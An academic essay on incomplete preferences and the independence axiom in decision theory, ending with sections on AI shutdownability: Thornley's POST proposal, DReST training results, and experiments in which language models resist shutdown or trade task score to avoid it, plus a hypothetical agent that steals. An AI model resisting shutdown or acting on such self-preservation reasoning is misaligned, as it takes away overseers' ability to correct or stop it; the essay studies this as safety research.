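An agent with incomplete preferences may have to be just as reliable in following its plans as one that violates independence. In the coin example, suppose an agent that looks at the coin then buys as planned with probability r and otherwise takes 0.05. Looking is worth 0.15r + 0.05(1 − r) under every model, while buying at once is worth 0.10. Both the maximin agent and the unanimity agent should therefore look if r is more than one half, and buy at once if it is less.

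But the two agents have different reasons to doubt that they will keep to the plan. The maximin agent knows that it will prefer 0.05 however the coin lands, so it has to be able to act against that preference or change it. The unanimity agent only needs to remember its plan and let the plan settle a choice that its preferences leave open. This is a considerable advantage for an agent that finds self-control hard. For one that carries out its plans automatically, the two kinds of preference are equally safe in this example, though following a plan is still easier to justify when the agent has no preference against it.

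## Does the defence of Levi's rule cover unanimity rules in general?

Seidenfeld defended only Levi's rule among the ways of giving up completeness. Other rules start from the same unanimity preferences and differ only in what the agent does when its models disagree. One agent may keep what it has, while another picks freely or turns to some further criterion. All these agents' preferences satisfy independence and never undergo a foreseen reversal, but how well the agents do in a series of choices depends on what they do when their models disagree.

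### Keeping a default

An agent with Bewley's inertia leaves its default only for an option that is better under every model. In Seidenfeld's coin example, this agent can buy the bet D at once for 0.40, or look at the coin first and then choose between taking a sure 0.05 and buying D for 0.35. We assume that its default after the toss is the sure 0.05.

| Choice after looking | Value if E has probability 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
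|---|---|---|---|
| Buy after heads | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Buy after tails | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Keep the default | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

1. After heads, buying is worse than the default if E has a probability below 0.40, so the agent keeps the 0.05.
2. After tails, buying is worse if E has a probability above 0.60, so the agent again keeps the 0.05.
3. Looking is therefore worth 0.05 under every model, while buying at once is worth 0.10. An agent that foresees this buys at once, even if looking is the default for its first move.

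The agent refuses free information, as the maximin agent did, and pays 0.05 more for D than it needed to. An agent without foresight looks at the coin, expecting to buy, and is left with 0.05. Neither agent's preferences violate independence. So an agent that gives up completeness but keeps independence may still refuse free information.

The result depends on which option is the default. Suppose the agent orders D for 0.35 before the toss and must cancel the order to get the 0.05. Under at least one model, the sure 0.05 is no better than buying, so the agent lets the order stand, and looking is worth 0.15. An agent could protect itself by always treating its own plan as the default, much as the history-based rules do. Inertia alone does not protect it, because inertia favours the status quo even when it isn't part of a good plan.

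### Comparing all the options together

Levi's rule forbids buying at once if the agent applies it to all five plans before the toss. Comparing the plans in pairs would also rule out buying at once here, because the plan to look and then buy either way beats it under every model.

Levi's rule and pairwise comparison disagree when no single plan is better under every model. Suppose the agent can buy after only one of the two results and must commit to heads or tails before the toss. Suppose also that the price of buying immediately is now 0.41.

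| Plan | Value if E has probability 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Look, then buy only after heads | −0.025 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Look, then buy only after tails | 0.225 | 0.10 | −0.025 |

Neither of the other two plans beats buying at once under every model, so a rule that compares options in pairs permits buying at once, and an agent that buys at once by default will still do so. Levi's rule forbids buying at once, because whatever the probability of E, one of the other plans is worth at least 0.10. Flipping a second coin to choose between those two plans would also be worth 0.10 under every model.

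Seidenfeld and colleagues turn this into an axiom. If an agent may not choose an option when it could also toss coins to choose among the options on its menu, it may not choose that option without the coins either. Levi's rule satisfies the axiom, but maximality, the pairwise rule that Bradley prefers, does not.

Stewart's *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* describes a way of choosing that helps explain the difference. An option is permissible if it is best in the whole menu according to at least one of several complete rankings. Levi's rule works roughly like this, with one ranking for each model. When there are finitely many options, a rule has this form exactly when it meets two conditions. Removing other options never makes a permissible option impermissible, and removing only impermissible options never makes another option permissible.

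### Levi's second step

Levi's rule often permits several options. In his 1986 book *Hard Choices*, Levi lets the agent choose among them by security, meaning how well each option does at its worst. If we measure security by the lowest expected value across the models, this second step is the maximin tie-break that leads to Ellsberg's choices.

Levi regards security as an innocuous way of breaking ties. Steele, in a 2007 paper on Ellsberg's puzzle, thinks there are good reasons to represent beliefs by sets of probabilities, and agrees that doing so can make Ellsberg's choices permissible. But she points out that this doesn't explain why someone would definitely prefer one bet in each pair. A second step could explain the preference, but she argues that this step violates more of expected utility theory than ordering alone.

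The urn example shows one way Levi's rule can violate independence. The rule's first step preserves independence, but its second step compares bets by their lowest values, as maximin does, so adding the same prize to both bets can reverse the choice.

Security also settles choices that are far from tied. Suppose the bet on black comes with a $15 bonus, making it worth about $32 under one model and $65 under the other. The bet on red is worth $33 under both. The second step still picks red, even though red is better by less than $2 under the first model and worse by about $32 under the second.

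We can show another effect with an example that Stewart takes from work by Jeffrey Helzner. The urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 others, but the 60 are now yellow or blue in an unknown proportion.

| Option | Red | Yellow | Blue | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | $3 | $0 | $3 | $1 |
| Red or yellow | $3 | $3 | $0 | $1 |
| Sure sum | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

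The expected values of the two bets always add up to $4, so at least one bet is worth $2 or more and the sure sum is never best. Levi's first step therefore permits only the bets, and the second permits either, because they are equally secure. If "red or yellow" is removed, the sure sum passes the first step, since it is better than "red or blue" when there are more than 45 yellow balls. The second step then selects the sure sum because it is more secure, so the agent may no longer choose "red or blue". Under the first step alone, removing options never makes a remaining option impermissible. Helzner (2011), in *Uncertainty in the Context of Pragmatist Philosophy and Rational Choice Theory*, notes that theories like Levi's allow violations of this condition.

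Levi has a good reply to the objection that the second step turns his rule into maximin. Offered all three options, a maximin agent takes the sure $1.50. Levi's agent can't, because the first step excludes that option and the second step compares the security of only the options that remain. And choosing red over black plus a bonus looks like a bad bargain only to someone who gives the two models similar weights, which Levi's agent has declined to do.

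Helzner traces this reluctance to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who warned against blocking the path of inquiry. An agent that settles on one probability for yellow rejects other proportions that are compatible with everything it knows. Choosing by security at least lets the agent act without rejecting any of them. The second step is also optional, since an agent may have no secondary criterion, or its permissible options may tie on the one it has. Stewart argues that the first step can still express the agent's neutrality between different ways of evaluating its options.

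These replies defend Levi's agent, but its choices still violate independence, even though its preferences satisfy it. Suppose some further criterion, whether security or another, always settles which of two options an agent takes. If the resulting choices satisfied transitivity, independence and continuity, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they would be those of an expected utility maximiser, and the gaps in the agent's preferences would not affect what it does. For the gaps to matter, the agent must either leave some choices open or violate one of these axioms, as choosing by security violates independence.

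### When no prize is preferred

Harvey Lederman's objection applies to the preferences themselves. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, he imagines Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks but can't always weigh one against the other. Someone offers her a coin toss that Lederman calls the Hard Game. If the coin lands heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles; if tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She prefers neither outcome to what she already has.

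Negative dominance is the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. It implies that Mira shouldn't prefer the game to what she has. Yet the game gives her an average gain of one matchstick and one marble, which she would gladly accept if it were certain.

A unanimity agent in Mira's position prefers the game. Suppose one of its models assigns a value of 0.25 to a matchstick and 0.75 to a marble, and the other reverses these values.

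| Option | Marbles worth more | Matchsticks worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what it has | 0 | 0 |
| Four matchsticks for two marbles | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Four marbles for two matchsticks | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| The Hard Game | 1 | 1 |

Lederman shows that the conflict doesn't depend on representing Mira's preferences by models. She is neutral about risk and values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last. She should therefore find a gamble that involves only one of the goods exactly as good as its average result. In the following steps, (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles:

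1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
2. By independence, a roll of a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4) is also as good as no change.
3. Improve the roll by replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Mira now prefers it to no change.
4. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) involves a risk only in matchsticks, so it is as good as (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
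5. By independence, the improved roll is therefore as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So Mira must prefer the game to what she has.

The proof needs a rich enough set of outcomes, including suitable trades in both directions that Mira can't rank against what she has. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that other assumptions can be weaker. Mira may accept some trades between the goods, as long as others still leave her without a preference. She may also value each extra marble less as she gets more.

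Negative dominance is harder to reject than the better-known principle in a puzzle by Caspar Hare. There, A and B are incomparable, and each remains incomparable with a slightly improved version of the other. One gamble gives A on heads and B on tails, and another gives the improved B on heads and the improved A on tails. However the coin lands, the second gamble's prize is not preferred to the first's. But if we swap the second gamble's prizes, it is better however the coin lands. Swapping the prizes of the Hard Game doesn't make it better in this way, because Mira prefers neither prize to what she has.

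### Which principle to give up

An agent can keep both independence and negative dominance if it takes enough models seriously. Lederman proves this with a set that includes every utility function on which more of either good is never worse. One of these functions assigns 1 to having at least as much of both goods as Mira has now, and 0 to everything else. It gives the Hard Game a value of 0 and keeping what she has a value of 1, so the models no longer all rank the two options the same way. But their rankings also differ for a coin toss between gaining 100 matchsticks and losing one, which the same function values at only 0.5. Lederman accepts that a rational agent may value single-good gambles differently from Mira, but sees nothing irrational about her way of valuing them.

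Anyone who keeps independence and Mira's attitude to single-good gambles has to reject negative dominance. Lederman is uneasy about this, because Mira would then have to prefer the game for some reason other than preferring its prizes. One explanation is that there is a complete ranking of what is better for Mira, but it is indeterminate which one. The game could then be determinately better than what she has even though neither prize is. People who think that neither option is better in such cases, even indeterminately, can't use this explanation.

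*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) finds a similar conflict when a choice affects several people. Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable. In one lottery, one person becomes an artist and another a banker, and a coin toss decides who gets which life. A second lottery gives both people a slightly better artist's life on heads and the same banker's life as before on tails. The second lottery offers each person better prospects, but neither of its outcomes is better overall than either outcome of the first.

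Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing negative dominance with a weaker principle, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ between completions. If we treat each model as one completion, unanimity preferences always satisfy this principle, because a lottery can have higher expected utility under a model only if that model ranks one of its outcomes above one of the other lottery's outcomes. In the Hard Game, the higher-ranked outcome is the marbles under one model and the matchsticks under the other.

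Levi's rule suggests another explanation. Suppose Mira can keep what she has or choose either of two prizes. A pairwise rule permits all three options, but if she is offered a coin toss between the prizes instead of a direct choice, it requires her to take the toss. Lederman finds it bizarre that she should suddenly have a clear choice, given that she doesn't care for coin tosses as such. Levi's rule already forbids her to keep what she has when she can choose either prize, because under each model one of the prizes is better. That makes it much less surprising that she must take the toss. But Lederman finds it implausible that she may keep what she has when only one prize is available and yet not when both are. Bradley made essentially the same complaint about steak, fish and chicken.

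Lederman also develops a theory that keeps negative dominance and gives up independence. An agent who follows it values a gamble at its average only when she can rank all its prizes, and she prefers better chances of better prizes. If Mira has no preferences beyond those the theory requires, she faces Seidenfeld's objection. Suppose she must choose between the original die roll and a coin toss. After heads, she can take an even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4), and after tails an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4). Each time, her only alternative is clearly worse. The toss amounts to the improved roll, so she rejects the original.

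If we replace these two later gambles with (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which Mira finds exactly as good, the coin toss becomes the Hard Game. She does not prefer the Hard Game to the original roll, so the original roll is acceptable again. Dynamic substitution therefore fails, even though she has given up completeness as well as independence. Keeping negative dominance in this way would lose the advantage that Seidenfeld claimed for giving up ordering alone.

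Lederman's proof concerns agents that can't rank some final outcomes. It doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about money and is unsure of the probabilities, since that agent can rank any two sums. But a similar pattern arises if we count unresolved bets as prizes. In Seidenfeld's coin example, the agent prefers D to a sure 0.40, but it would not prefer either of the bets that D may turn into after the toss.

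This pattern can also leave an agent worse off if it may reconsider after the toss. Suppose Mira, with the two models above, can refuse her prize once the coin has landed. If she keeps what she has unless a prize is better under both models, she will refuse either prize, and the game will be worth nothing to her. She would therefore give up almost all of the game's value to remove her option to refuse. If she instead followed her plan to accept whichever prize she won, she could keep that option without giving anything up and would never have to act against a preference.

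## Which departure suits an AI agent?

The dispute raises two questions about AI systems that don't arise for people: what preferences capable systems will end up with, and what preferences designers should try to give them. AI safety researchers have often answered the first by appealing to "coherence theorems". They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated plan, and that capable agents won't follow such plans and will therefore maximise expected utility. An expected utility maximiser might well resist shutdown, since it can achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to run.

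### Pressure to complete preferences

Thornley replies that no theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem establish which agents maximise expected utility, but not what happens to agents that don't. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closer to supporting the step. It shows that a policy for responding to observations avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under probabilities that give every possibility some chance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

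Even if money pumps show that an agent with gaps in its preferences is irrational, it doesn't follow that capable AI systems will lack gaps. A system that knows which offers are coming can avoid losses from its gaps by following Thornley's policy on options it has turned down, so it has no reason to fill them.

A different reply is that gaps are wasteful even if nobody exploits them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell discuss an agent that always keeps whichever pizza topping it already has. Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with such an agent, but he now argues that it could do better, even by its original preferences, if it committed itself to more complete ones.

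Suppose an agent has two models and accepts a change only if it is better under both. It will receive one of two offers, with equal chances. One is worth 5 under model 1 and −1 under model 2, and the other is worth −1 under model 1 and 5 under model 2. The agent would refuse either offer. But committing in advance to accept whichever comes is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2 under both models, so the agent prefers to commit. It then acts like an expected utility maximiser that gives the models equal weight.

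This is a good reason not to build an agent that always keeps what it has. But the agent doesn't need to complete its preferences to get the benefit, because it could plan to accept either offer. Petersen makes the general point that an agent can't gain by committing to a different plan if no available plan is better, by its own standards, than the one it follows.

A critic in the same online debate argues that anyone who can build an agent that follows Petersen's rule can just as easily build a similarly powerful one with complete preferences, which doesn't need the rule and will often be simpler. That seems right, but whether developers end up with the simpler agent depends on how they train it. Thornley notes that in the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, there is always an optimal policy that involves no randomness. Training may therefore teach an agent to choose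 the same way every time, as if it had no gaps in its preferences. This pressure exists even if nobody offers the agent a money pump, so a designer who wants gaps will probably have to train for them.

### Gaps about shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have one specific kind of gap in their preferences. The aim is an agent that lets people shut it down, doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either to keep running or to stop. It is neutral only if the two are exactly equally good, and then any small improvement to either ends its neutrality.

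POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST ranks many pairs of same-length lives, for instance by how much money it makes for its user, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths. This lack of preference must remain however much either life is improved.

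Requiring unanimity among a few models doesn't produce gaps that large. Suppose a short life is worth 10 under one model and 4 under another, while a long life is worth 4 and 10. The agent can't rank them. But if the long life improves to 11 and 17, it is worth more under both models, so the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown to get it. For the gap to remain after every improvement, the values the models assign to a longer life would have to differ without limit.

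Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random. This could be dangerous if the options were resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent can't be certain how long it will run, so its real choices are between gambles in which every length has some chance. For those gambles, he derives a condition called neutrality, under which the agent never gives up anything to make some lengths more likely than others.

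His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 |

An expected utility maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it allows shutdown. The neutral agent considers each length separately. Even though its goal is useless to people, it allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length. Thornley expects resistance to leave an agent at least slightly worse off at any given length in almost every situation. He grants that a neutral agent might still block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the button.

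Neutrality conflicts with independence. Suppose resisting shutdown loses the agent a paperclip only if shutdown comes early, so that a long life yields three paperclips either way. The neutral agent still prefers to allow shutdown. Both options include a 10% chance of a long life with three paperclips, and under independence, removing this shared part can't change the ranking. Without it, allowing shutdown gives a short life with one paperclip for certain, while resisting gives a 1/9 chance of a short life with none and an 8/9 chance of a long life with three. The agent has no preference between these, because only one could give it a long life. Thornley's derivation also assumes negative dominance, the principle that Lederman found hard to combine with independence.

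Thornley then extends neutrality to cases where one option is better at some lengths and worse at others. The agent adds up the utility it expects at each length and ignores how likely each length is. Thornley notes that this gives the agent complete preferences over all the choices it should face once deployed. The proposal therefore relies on gaps in the agent's preferences during training to produce a deployed agent that ranks all its options but violates independence.

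Such an agent can foresee reversing its preferences. Suppose it weights early and late shutdown equally and may have to choose between a quick job that earns its user $2 and a slow job that earns $5 only if shutdown comes late. It faces this choice only if a warning sign appears, which has a 90% chance of happening if shutdown will come early and a 10% chance if it will come late. Beforehand, planning to take the quick job scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and planning to take the slow job scores 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. After the warning, the agent still weights early and late shutdown equally, ignoring what the sign implies about which is more likely, so the quick job scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the slow job scores 5. It takes the slow job, although it would have paid beforehand to rule that out.

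Thornley's general answer to money pumps is that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. Philosophers may call this irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible. However, an agent that gives up independence would have to act against a present preference to stick to its plan. Thornley's policy for agents with incomplete preferences avoids this.

### Training experiments

The training method, called DReST, gives the agent less reward each time it repeats a length. The agent faces the same situation many times and can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it earns the most reward by choosing lengths at random and performing as well as it can at each one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. tested this on simple agents that moved around a grid. The agents learned to randomise between lengths and to pursue their goal effectively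 at each one.

In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always picks the same one of two lengths, to 1, for one that picks each half the time. In unfamiliar grids, conventionally trained networks scored 0 and DReST networks scored about 0.75. The DReST networks also collected 74% of the coin value available at their chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for the conventionally trained ones.

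The team also fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 prompts, most of which let the model choose both when to shut down and how well to do a task. On new tasks, DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, while conventionally fine-tuned models scored below 0.06. Conventional fine-tuning lowered all four models' neutrality scores, in one case from 0.23 to 0.03, which fits the worry that ordinary training removes gaps in preferences.

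A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to reduce the chance of early shutdown, a choice their training had not covered. In one prompt, a model is writing a legal brief. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early, which would give it a score of 3. Otherwise it will score 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowers both scores by 2. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model would decline. The table shows how often the models made this trade, both in this test and in a second one where it raised the expected score by at most 0.6.

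| Model | Main test, conventional | Main test, DReST | Small gains, conventional | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST made every model less willing to accept a lower score to influence shutdown, but on the main test they all still did so about two thirds of the time or more. Greater randomness in their answers doesn't fully explain the drop, because the DReST models still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so raised the score at some length and lowered it at none. The models were answering questions about imagined shutdowns, and even there, randomising between lengths fell well short of neutrality.

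### Is neutrality worth its cost?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. In one of Thorstad's grids, the agent can press a button to extend its life from two steps to five. A neutral agent randomises between the two lengths, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

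Thornley gives a similar example, in which an agent makes money for its user. It can earn $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or get $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it makes another $100. Stealing brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals, even though its expected total is $3 from stealing and $100 from working. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft, because it won't resist.

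Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends partly on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that a shutdown request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so an agent that cares about people's preferences may want to comply. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, three leading models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

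Thornley intends POST for cases where attempts to align an agent, or to make it averse to resisting shutdown, have already failed. Thorstad's argument gives some reason to think such cases will be rarer than Thornley fears, but it doesn't show that neutrality would be useless in them.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that AI systems should allow for gaps in people's preferences. Developers commonly ask people to choose between two answers from a language model, then train the model on their choices. Someone who can't compare the answers still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat the switch as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer to that person.

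For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues instead give up continuity, so that a shutdown instruction would take priority over any amount of success at the task. The agent could still have preferences about how long it runs and consider its chances of early shutdown when it plans its work. They leave how to build such a priority into a system for future work.

### Updateless agents

Other researchers would have AI agents give up independence. In a 2022 comment on the forum LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant called the concept of expected utility maximisation "a mistake". According to Garrabrant, every known argument for utility assumes that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which it would have observed something else. An updateless agent keeps caring about those worlds. It judges whole policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation,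 and follows the best one.

The LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), which draws on Garrabrant's comment, accepts Hammond's proof but points out that an agent can avoid the conclusion by giving up separability while still carrying out its plans. This is McClennen's position, and an updateless agent with the Allais preferences would likewise take Y after E.

The essay's main example is an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of their wealth and so treats the same bet differently depending on whether gains compound. One reader objected that an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would make the same choices, so the investor may not violate independence. The author replied that the two choose differently when gains add up without compounding. Another reader pointed out that expected utility maximisers also stick to their plans, so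 the essay needed a case where the investor's plan conflicts with what they would choose if deciding afresh.

Thornley raised Gustafsson's objection that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. The author answered that the investor has only one preference, which is about the whole course of their wealth and never changes. This answer resembles Machina's defence and, like it, gives no reason to have such preferences.

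In further discussion, the essay's author accepted that an updateless agent may rank policies by their expected utility. Its preferences among policies then satisfy independence, even if its individual choices seem to violate it. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, recalled that it came partly from noticing a type of uncertainty that doesn't fit the independence axiom. But the first version still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a placeholder.

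Updatelessness therefore weakens an argument for independence, but it does not show that an agent should violate independence. It helps agents with incomplete preferences at least as much as it helps agents that violate independence, since agents with incomplete preferences can keep to a policy without acting against a present preference.

### Memory, copying and the cost of inaction

A designer may be able to build an agent that stores a plan and carries it out. Self-control would then no longer be a reason to favour incomplete preferences, but resolute agents and agents with incomplete preferences would both depend on their records.

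Thornley notes that an agent that copies its own parameters produces copies with the same preferences. But a copy of the parameters may not include the history of a particular task, such as which options the agent has turned down. Suppose one copy gives up A, worth (10, 4), for B, worth (4, 10), and then hands the task to a fresh copy. If someone offers the fresh copy A-minus, worth (9, 3), in exchange for B, it may accept, because it has never turned down A. Each copy has made a permissible choice, but together they have lost 1 under both models. The copies would need a shared record of their plan to prevent this, whereas an expected utility maximiser could hand over the task without one.

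Retraining creates the opposite problem, because an agent can remain bound by commitments that no longer serve their purpose. Suppose the agent has swapped A for B, and its designers then find that model 2 was wrong and remove it. A-minus is now worth 9 to the agent and B only 4. But if the agent still refuses anything worse than an option it turned down, it must keep B, because A-minus is worse than A, which was worth 10. Petersen's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that preferences stay the same. Designers should be able to cancel an agent's plans when they change its preferences. This matters most for a resolute agent, which they have built to carry out plans that its later preferences oppose.

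Gaps also leave open what the agent should do when its models disagree. If an AI assistant does nothing, the consequences usually fall on its users, whereas a person who does nothing often bears them personally. Asking a person may therefore be a better default for an assistant than doing nothing. In the assistance game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, the assistant can act, do nothing or defer to the user. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the user, who knows which it is. Acting and doing nothing both have an expected value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 5, because the user will allow the action only when it helps.

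An expected utility maximiser that is uncertain what the user wants would also defer here, so an assistant doesn't need gaps in its preferences to have a reason to ask. But a unanimity agent whose default is to ask will do so whenever its models disagree, even over something trivial, while the maximiser asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. Asking also doesn't help if the user can't compare the options either or has no time to answer.

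### Four designs compared

The table below applies the four meanings of dynamic safety to four designs. "Levi's rule with memory" means the agent applies Levi's rule to whole plans at the start, picks an admissible plan and keeps to it.

| Test | Unanimity with a default | Levi's rule with memory | Resolute maximin | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids dominated outcomes | No, it can miss sure gains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
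| Never pays to avoid choices or information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carries out its plans | Yes, if it foresees its later choices | Yes, without acting against a present preference | Yes, but it may have to override or change a present preference | Yes |
| Satisfies dynamic substitution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The results for Levi's rule and resolute maximin assume that the agent knows what choices may arise, keeps all its models and never loses its plan. Unanimity with a default does worst on the first two tests, but its protection against losing trades doesn't depend on memory, so it suits a system with unreliable records as long as keeping the default is harmless. Levi's rule is the better choice for a system with reliable records. It also has an advantage over resolute maximin, which fails dynamic substitution and needs a stronger form of commitment.

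An agent that maximizes expected utility passes every test without needing a record, but it has to give its models exact weights. With equal weights, A and B are both worth 7. If the weight on model 1 rises from 50% to 51%, A is worth 7.06 and B 6.94, so the agent always chooses A. If nobody has evidence for one weight over the other, the agent's choice depends on an arbitrary number. Levi's rule avoids this, though the agent still needs a way to pick one of the admissible plans.

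None of the four tests measures whether people can stop the agent. In the paperclip example, the expected utility maximiser passes them all and still resists shutdown. An agent that follows Levi's rule does the same if paperclips have the same value in each of its models. Thornley's neutral agent allows shutdown, although it may pay to restrict its own later choices. A designer who is mainly worried about shutdown could reasonably choose the neutral agent, despite its worse performance on these tests.
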